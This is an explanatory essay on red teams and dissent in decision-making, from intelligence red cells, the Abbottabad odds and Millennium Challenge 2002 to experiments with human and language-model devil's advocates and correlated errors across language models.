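In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies. The act required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct "red-team analysis" of their work "as appropriate." It did not require a permanent team to do the analysis. A Foreign Policy article, as quoted on the blog Red Teams, therefore overstates the requirement when it says that every intelligence agency had to have a red team after the attacks.

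Since 2007, the director's Directive 203 has required analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, say how uncertain their judgments are, and separate evidence from assumptions. It also requires them to include alternative analysis "where appropriate." Both rules therefore leave much discretion to the agencies whose work a red team would criticize.

### Whether structured techniques work

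Agencies have tried to meet these standards partly through structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for exposing weak reasoning. In a key assumptions check, analysts list what their conclusion takes for granted and test each item. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, they list every plausible explanation and look for evidence against each one.

In 2016, Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, reported that no agency they studied routinely measured whether the techniques improved its work. The three researchers, from the RAND Corporation, reviewed 63 intelligence papers and found signs of the techniques in 18:

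| Papers reviewed | Number | With signs of structured techniques |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. This is weak evidence that the techniques are valuable, since a paper built around several scenarios will almost inevitably consider several outcomes. The researchers did not check whether any of the papers were right. They also noted that one paper presented a Team A and a Team B without saying whether the analysts really disagreed.

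The experiments that Artner and colleagues summarize had mixed results. In 2000, structured testing of hypotheses clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial but had little effect in another. In 2004, the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced participants' tendency to favor evidence for what they already believed, but only among those with no professional background in intelligence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found in two experiments that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that scenarios are meant to prepare policymakers for several futures rather than predict one.

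A later experiment, reported in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018) by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, was more discouraging. Analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than untrained analysts from the same cohort. A statistical correction worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

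About a third of the 80 analysts who answered a survey at one American agency said they never used the techniques. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that generic methods can't replace knowledge of how a foreign political system works or where a report came from. This is a fair objection to relying on techniques alone. It also applies to the Red Cell's early staffing, since an outsider may notice a bad assumption but still need an expert to tell whether a particular report supports it.

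### The odds at Abbottabad

In early 2011, the CIA suspected that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was circumstantial, and the compound could have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse. President Barack Obama's advisors gave him very different odds:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
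| The CIA officer leading the search | 90% or 95% |
| Most people at a meeting in March | about 80% |
| Leon Panetta, the CIA's director | 60% to 80% |
| Michael Morell, Panetta's deputy | 60% |
| Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center | about 40% |
| The lowest estimates | 30% or 40% |

Most of these figures come from Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) and the radio station WUSF (2014). Leiter's comes from a Bob Woodward article quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), and Panetta's comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Osama bin Laden's Death One Month Later*.

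Obama complained that the numbers disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information, and he treated the odds as about even. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have averaged the estimates. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally credible, their average is 69%. They compare this to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which one. If 40% of the marbles are red in one urn and 80% in the other, the chance of drawing red is 60%. A president who says 50% is giving the low estimates extra weight, perhaps out of caution. Caution should affect how good the odds must be before he orders a raid, not his estimate of the odds.

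Averaging advisors' estimates makes sense only if they have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises the chance to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. If the two clues are independent, someone who knows both should put the chance at about 84%, far above either estimate. In the Abbottabad case, however, Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and differed because of past experience. He had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, which made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial information.

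Friedman and Zeckhauser say that the lowest estimate, 40%, should count for less because it came from a red team instructed to doubt the evidence. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. But a president who knew how much such a team usually underestimates could correct for it instead. If its estimates were typically 20 points too low, its 40% would become 60%, and the average would be 74%. Woodward, however, attributes the 40% to Leiter himself, and if that was his honest view, it deserved full weight. Obama could have settled the matter by asking the skeptics for both their best case against the evidence and the odds they actually believed.

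*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, argues that by "50/50" Obama meant that he didn't know and had to decide anyway, not that he was estimating a probability. That may well be so, but he still had to judge whether the chance of finding bin Laden justified risking American lives and a clash with Pakistan, and a 69% chance makes a better case for the raid than a 50% chance. The difference didn't change his decision, because he approved the raid even at 50%.

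American commandos killed bin Laden in the compound on May 2. That single outcome is only weak evidence that the most confident officer was the best judge, because events given a 95% chance should happen only about 2.4 times as often as events given a 40% chance.

An average also leaves out how much the odds might change if the president waited. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts report this separately. Waiting may make sense even at 69% if another month of surveillance would probably settle the question, but if nothing more is likely to turn up, it only gives the target time to leave.

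### Millennium Challenge 2002

Red teams also play the enemy in war games. In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge to test "rapid decisive operations," a plan for winning wars quickly through better information and coordination. The game was set in 2007 and pitted an American force, called Blue, against Red, the forces of a renegade general in a country on the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the Red commander.

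Van Riper's report on the game, the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became partly public after a review in 2024. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal to aircraft with lights. On July 27, with a Blue ultimatum about to expire, he struck first, attacking the fleet with missiles and aircraft.

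A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that the attack had destroyed major warships and amphibious ships. He later decided that one cruiser should not count as destroyed, because a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from the air. The exercise's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they reached this result by working out the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

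The controllers then took away most of Red's freedom. New rules on July 29 let Blue, but not Red, start combat at night. From that day, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to Red's forces himself. Red had to switch on its air-defense radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. Later they had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough force to attack them all. When Blue failed to find the Red general, the controllers scripted his location until his planned death on August 9.

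Restoring the fleet was sensible, because real troops were taking part in live exercises on fixed dates and stopping after the first battle would have wasted most of the preparation. But the controllers could have recorded Red's victory as one result and started a second trial in which Red was still free to fight. After July 29, the game could test whether the troops could carry out the plan, but not whether the plan would work against an enemy who made his own decisions.

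Van Riper was not neutral about a game he thought he had won, but his report quotes the controllers' messages, including one in which they said they had spent most of the day arranging conditions so that Blue could proceed. He also rated several of the restrictions as minor. The official analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, so the organizers could have called almost any outcome a success, including Red's victory.

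### How standing red teams fade

An organization can also leave a red team's findings intact and do nothing about them. Zenko describes a small Federal Aviation Administration team, set up in 1995, that repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners, but the agency did little to make the airlines improve. Years after the 2001 attacks, government auditors with no special training got banned items through in 67 of 70 attempts.

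Red teams also depend on the support of whoever is in charge. In another interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko said commanders worry that dissent will hurt morale and unity among people who work together up to 20 hours a day. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, set up its red team in April 2006 because Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered it to. Zenko later advised a government agency that wanted a red team for its work on Syria. When he explained what a red team needs to succeed, the officials realized their superiors would not accept the criticism.

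The US Army tried to make red teaming part of an officer's education. Its school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, opened in 2004 and had officers practice questioning plans. The exercises in its 2015 handbook included "Four Ways of Seeing" and "Alternative Futures Analysis." The Army closed the school in 2021. Such a school is hard to defend in a budget dispute because its main benefit is the mistakes it prevents.

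The Red Cell was still operating in 2021, which makes it unusually durable. The CIA doesn't publish the Red Cell's size or most of its papers, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff cuts the agency began in 2025 have affected it, or whether officials still read its work as closely as Gates and Hadley did.

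## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments can test how much influence an objection loses when listeners know, as readers of Red Cell papers did, that the objector's job was to disagree. Researchers can decide who objects and whether that person believes the objection. Management researchers and psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s.

### Assigned critics in strategy exercises

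Many early experiments asked participants to choose a strategy for a company. Some groups followed the "expert" approach and worked from a plan prepared by staff experts. Others used consensus, discussing the problem until they agreed. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacked the plan without having to offer a better one. Dialectical inquiry set the plan against a counterplan built on opposite assumptions.

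Schweiger and colleagues compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in 1986 and again in 1989. The participants in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) were fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning in their jobs. By then, several studies had found that groups made better decisions with either form of conflict than with consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) looked for the reason in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* by comparing each group's work with that of its members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, and consensus groups did not. Assigned conflict apparently helped groups use abilities they already had.

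Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan. But in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, dialectical inquiry left companies better placed for the long term, and participants liked it most. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, statistically pooled a disputed set of studies and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them.

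The case for using some assigned conflict instead of none is stronger. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite two later reviews, one by Schwenk, as concluding that both methods improve group decisions. They add that the improvement may come entirely from the more structured discussion that either method produces, rather than from dissent.

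Some of these experiments had no devil's advocate in the room. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received the critique in writing or on videotape. A study like this tests whether a critique is useful, but not how people treat a colleague who has to deliver one.

### Role-players and believers

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared assigned critics with a minority that sincerely disagreed. An earlier study had found that people who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their initial opinion, but its participants did not know what the advocate really believed. The 2001 experiment therefore used three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere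 minority led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did.

Most surprisingly, the assignment seems to have weakened the effect even when the advocate believed the objection and the listeners knew it. Perhaps listeners who know that someone has to object feel less need to work out why. George Ball was in much the same position as that advocate when he opposed the Vietnam War as President Johnson's official devil's advocate. However, the experiment measured the solutions people thought of, and a group that thinks of better solutions can still make a bad decision.

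Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured the choice itself, using a task called a hidden profile. Each group member knows some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The researchers arrange the facts so that members initially prefer the wrong option and can find the right one only by combining what they know. In the original hidden-profile experiment, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose correctly when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided.

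Disagreement did not help groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment, although the researchers had expected it to. Groups that were meant to start out divided chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that were meant to start in agreement. In a 2002 study, however, half the groups succeeded when all three members began with different preferences, compared with 5% of groups with one dissenter and none of those that agreed. The study had only three options, so each fully divided group had a member who favored the right answer from the start. That member might have made the difference, whether or not disagreement itself helped.

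The 2006 experiment solved this problem by giving 135 three-person groups four job candidates to choose from, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups whose members shared the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Divided groups found the best candidate significantly more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate at the start, and more often still when a member had. One dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Divided groups did better mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively, though their discussions were also somewhat less biased.

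A sincere dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong. This helps a leader who can see that two advisors disagree but can't judge which is correct.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested both real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate, putting 201 employees and managers into three-person groups. In some groups, everyone preferred the same option, while others had a majority and a minority. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers observed whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favored. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did, and the groups' level of confidence partly explained this.

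Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study why groups keep putting money into a failing choice. This tendency fell over several decisions in groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The role may work best when someone in the group already has doubts, because the advocate makes it normal to express them.

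### Why the results seem to conflict

The results of these studies seem to conflict on whether devil's advocates work, mostly because researchers compared devil's advocates with different alternatives and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Compared a devil's advocate with | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and Sandberg | Consensus | Quality of recommendations, relative to the average member | The advocate helped |
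| Valacich and Schwenk | An expert's plan, or dialectical inquiry | Number of alternatives and quality of the choice | The advocate did best |
| Nemeth and colleagues | A sincere minority | Number and quality of solutions | The sincere minority did better |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Real disagreement | Bias in the search for information | Real disagreement did better |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Real disagreement, alone or combined with an advocate | Persistence with a losing choice | Persistence fell when groups had both |

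Most of the results are consistent with an assigned critic being better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. The earlier study in which role-play strengthened people's first opinion fits less well, because it suggests that an advocate can make a group more one-sided. But that study measured what people thought, while the strategy experiments measured what groups recommended. People may privately defend their first opinion and still correct a weak plan after hearing its faults.

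More creative thinking and a more balanced search for information do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that a more creative solution may not be a better one.

A leader can't order advisors to disagree sincerely, but asking them to write down their preferences before a meeting would take little effort and reveal some real disagreement. If they all agree, the leader can either assign a critic or have none, and the strategy experiments support assigning one.

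### Language models as devil's advocates

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can take over the critic's role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) explains that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe, so their objections can be superficial. Always playing the antagonist can also strain a person's relations with the group, whereas a model doesn't depend on the group's approval.

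*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of an LLM devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups. Each group predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using advice from an AI program separate from the devil's advocate. The researchers had deliberately trained this advisory program on unrepresentative data. Its predictions were correct for 62.5% of most kinds of defendant, but for only 37.5% of Black defendants with few earlier crimes.

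A language model, GPT-3.5, then played the devil's advocate. The researchers tested four versions, which opposed either the program's prediction or the majority view, and either asked a few questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion. Only the version that opposed the program throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which on a right-or-wrong question is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case in the eight that each group judged. The result only just reached statistical significance, and with four versions tested, it could well be luck.

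None of the four versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the program when it was wrong. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use one AI to catch another's mistakes. A critic that opposed every prediction gave no indication of which ones were wrong. It also had no information about how the program had been trained, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that such information might have helped.

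Groups that argued with the most effective critic made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance lowest. They also valued their teammates' information less. A group's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a critic is helping.

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) gives another reason for caution about such measures. Anyone who chose an AI advisor by the study's score for discussion quality would choose the one that agreed with them. The study involved 905 people and AI teammates that were either contrarian or supportive. On a creative task, groups of three people scored 0.12 standard deviations above average. Groups in which a contrarian AI replaced one person scored 0.74 below average, and those with a supportive AI instead scored 0.71 above. On an ethics task, the contrarian AI made little difference, and groups with the supportive AI again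 scored higher.

### Better discussions and better decisions

Two larger experiments used hidden profiles to test whether a language model could improve a group's choice. They reached opposite results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city for a sporting event. All five members had information that favored the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o acted as a facilitator. It drew out quiet members and kept track of the arguments but did not play devil's advocate. Those groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no help. Fewer of them chose the best city (23% versus 31%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

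If groups with the AI facilitator had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city. Many groups had this evidence and still chose the city they had preferred at the start. A facilitator that only asks for more information can't do much about this, but a critic who points out that the group's own list favors the other city might.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. GPT-5 monitored the chat and could summarize it, encourage quiet members or play devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. It had access to the candidates' ratings only through what members said, but it also had a description of which member had information on which subject. The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 32.6% without the AI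 to 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to everyone or privately to each member.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can improve a group's decision, but it doesn't show that devil's advocacy was responsible, because the researchers did not test any of the three kinds of help separately. Nearly everyone received a summary, while 56% of participants saw a devil's advocate message when the AI wrote privately and 76% did when it wrote to the whole group.

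A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading a last holdout in groups where most members already had the right answer. That is useful for a hiring committee that must agree, but much less so for a president who can decide without a unanimous vote.

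The members' first preferences may also help explain why the two experiments had different results. In the hiring task, each member's information favored a different candidate, so the groups began with real disagreement, and one member already leaned toward the right answer. Alsobay and colleagues had steered every member toward the same wrong answer. The experiments also used different models and group sizes, so it isn't possible to say which difference mattered most. A good next test would add only a devil's advocate to groups that share a wrong preference.

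### Groups with a hierarchy

In most of these groups, everyone had equal standing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, created a hierarchy among 48 people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior," and the seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. The researchers encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

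Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the process also rose. People did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. The tasks had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the decisions improved.

The same team tested a second system with 96 people in 24 groups in Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. Some groups had the same AI critic as before. In others, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it rewrote and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature.

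The private channel was meant to protect juniors but made them feel less safe to disagree. They rated their safety at 3.17 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 in an ordinary chat. They wrote somewhat more but saw the seniors ignore their arguments. Juniors whose groups had only the AI's own counterarguments were happier with the outcome, and one said that the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But across the study, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

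These two studies probably aren't independent evidence about the AI critic. The juniors' safety scores with the critic have the same average (4.08) and spread (2.15) in both, which suggests that the larger study includes the smaller one's data. The finding that juniors liked the critic may therefore rest on only 12 juniors.

As with Ball, dissent became more comfortable, but the decision usually stayed the same. Not every such decision was necessarily a failure, since the seniors' safe option may have been sensible.

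### Whether people discount an AI's objection

People may discount what an AI devil's advocate says because it was told to object, and also because it is a machine. There are signs of both. One senior in the 2026 study said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Others noticed that the AI changed its position as the group's opinion changed, and some came to see it as merely contrarian. A human devil's advocate who switched sides to keep opposing the majority would probably lose credibility too.

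The juniors' private messages come closest to separating an objection's sincerity from its label. The objections were sincere and came from a person, but the seniors thought they came from an AI and often dismissed them, which suggests that the label can weaken even a sincere objection. However, the seniors had more power and might have dismissed the same objections under the juniors' own names. The AI's rewriting may also have made the arguments less convincing, and one junior complained that it had made an idea sound too formal.

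Chiang and colleagues hoped that language models could avoid the problem of role-playing by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints." Their critic could not usefully do this, because it opposed whatever they told it to oppose. An AI that gives its own answer before it sees anyone else's is closer to a sincere dissenter, since it is free to agree. None of these experiments compared such an AI with one that had to object.

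None of them compared an AI critic with a human devil's advocate or a sincere human dissenter either, so we can't tell from this evidence whether people discount an AI's objections more or less than a person's. A direct test would show different groups the same objection and vary only its stated source. Some would hear that a colleague believed it, others that a colleague had been assigned to argue it, and others that it came from an AI, either following instructions or giving its own assessment. Half of the objections should be wrong, because otherwise a group that gave in to every objection would look wiser than one that judged them carefully.

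The AI critics in these studies ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-5, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Some participants ignored GPT-3.5 because it kept repeating itself or asked about facts that nobody had. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they may not persuade people who ignore AI on principle.

### From the laboratory to a cabinet

The hidden-profile task is a good model of the problem Israel faced before October 2023, when nobody combined the separate warnings about Hamas. An AI could help by asking each official for information the others don't have, if the officials are allowed to share it with the AI.

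Most other conditions in the experiments are very different from those in a government. Córdova and colleagues' groups typically talked for under eight minutes, and Lee and colleagues' groups had 20 minutes per decision. Kennedy's advisors argued for days about the missiles in Cuba. The participants in the AI studies were mostly strangers who would never meet again, so they risked little by objecting. Even in the groups with a hierarchy, the junior had only a bonus of 5,000 won at stake, less than $4. An official who contradicts a president may lose access or a career. Sincere dissent is probably harder to get in a government than in the experiments, so it may help less in practice than their results suggest.

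Ministers and their staffs know far more about their subjects than participants who have just read a page of facts, so a sincere objection from a minister or staff member may contain much better information than one raised in a laboratory. The early studies with managers are somewhat closer to this situation than the online experiments, but those managers were still working on exercises.

A president who encourages a fierce argument in cabinet also needs the losing side to carry out the decision. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) studied real top management teams and found that conflict had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions, on consensus and on how willingly members accepted the result. A short experiment ends when the group has chosen, so it misses much of the harm conflict can do afterward.

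## Shared errors among language models from different developers

Asking a chatbot from a second company helps a leader only where the two models make different mistakes. Israel's warning bodies all failed in 2023 partly because they used similar information and methods. Language models from different developers also overlap in the information and methods they use.

### How often models make the same mistake

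*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of shared errors. It compared the answers of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, the models agreed on 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

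When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer slightly more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

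These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the same test would also agree more often than chance. When the answer key is mistaken, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same error, which could inflate the overlap among the most accurate models in particular.

Shared errors can limit the benefit of a vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study treats as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would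 be right 98.7% of the time.

### Why models converge

Developers build their models in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) points to large shared collections of web pages, similar designs and the common practice of training models to predict the next word. Developers then adjust their models using people's ratings of answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests that this feedback may lead models toward the same idea of a helpful reply.

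Some developers also train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists distillation, overlapping data and shared tests among the reasons why different developer names are weak evidence of independence between models.

Nobody knows how much each cause contributes, partly because companies keep the details of training secret. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a small experiment in which three models' errors became slightly less alike after extra training on people's preferences. This is evidence against feedback as the whole explanation, but the training was too brief to show much about what happens at a large developer.

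Some of the convergence may come from progress. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, which differ from one model to the next, but still fail on questions that are hard or misleading for all of them. Using a model with a different design may not reduce shared errors much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities rather than text. Ordinary language models repeated 96% of its most confident errors, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent.

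### False agreement

False agreement occurs when two advisors accept the same false claim, so no disagreement warns the user. It depends on how often each advisor is wrong and on their error correlation, written r. This is the degree to which they tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 if their errors are independent to 1 if they always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

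False agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept. The product p₁p₂ is the share that both would accept if their errors were independent, and the rest of the overlap comes from the correlation.

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims (0.1 × 0.1). If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both accept 3.7% (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09). Out of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 100, and the second catches 63 of those mistakes, compared with 90 if their errors were independent.

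Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' error rates mostly explain why the reduction was so small. If two models each accept about 20% of false claims, they will both accept 4% of them by chance, and lowering the correlation by 0.1 reduces false agreement by only 1.6 percentage points. With a second method of reading the models' judgments, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them.

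The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families. That rate can never exceed the error rate of the better model, so an accurate second model is a safer choice than an unusual but unreliable one.

These results come from probes, simple statistical tools that estimate a model's judgment from its internal activity. Users see only the models' written answers, which shared more errors. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted both methods to label the same number of claims true, false agreement was 13.3% for the written answers and 9.1% for the probes.

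A user can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, they must have accepted the same false claim. The check misses errors where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Well-trained models rarely contradict themselves, so most of their shared errors are probably of this kind.

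### How many votes a panel is worth

A leader who consults many models needs to know how much evidence their agreement provides. The effective number of votes is how many fully independent advisors would give as much evidence as the panel. For n advisors with an average error correlation of r, it is:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

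The majority answer of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two related tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a user would not know in advance which model was best. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

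Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on these tests. But the comparison favors people, because the answer counted as right was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A mistake that most people share would count as correct.

Hossain and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Their main panel had ten judges, which were really five small models that each used two sets of instructions. The average correlation was about 0.21, and the ten were worth 3.51 votes. The researchers also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of replies:

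| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Five small models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies counted as fewer than one and a half effective votes, yet their majority vote was the most accurate. The five small models' mistakes were more varied but also much more numerous. Effective votes measure how much a panel's members add to one another, and a leader also has to consider how accurate each member is.

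The figure for the three leading models is less certain than it looks because each made only about 32 mistakes on the 400 pairs. If a dozen of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for over a third of each model's supposed mistakes, and all three models would share those mistakes.

Agreement among models can be very reliable on simple facts. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three sets of instructions, to check claims such as whether a product description gave the right color. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority did better than any one of them. An expert who reviewed 100 of their unanimous verdicts overturned none, which makes an error rate much above 3% unlikely for such verdicts. These questions could be answered from the text the models were given, which is true of few questions that reach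 a president.

### Shared leanings in advice

Models can also share preferences on questions that have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their replies were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most replies compared time to a river.

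In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these percentages mean little without a comparison with people. Even replies that expressed different ideas typically scored 70% to 72% because they answered the same request. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. But some excess similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and 80.5% of the replies they collected still used the river metaphor. Changing the instructions made the replies more varied, so a leader may get more options by asking for them explicitly.

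Business strategy is closer to political advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave models seven common business dilemmas. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly preferred long-term strategies to short-term ones, and preferred using AI to assist workers to using it to replace them. Levina (2026) describes the choices as almost uniform across thousands of simulations. A manager who consulted three models could easily mistake their shared preference for three separate judgments of the company.

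Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and about 250 people what was legally reasonable in 25 situations, for example how many days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. The models' answers varied less than the people's and tended to favor the government and corporations more. A minister who asks several models whether a new police power is reasonable may therefore hear less opposition than the public would express.

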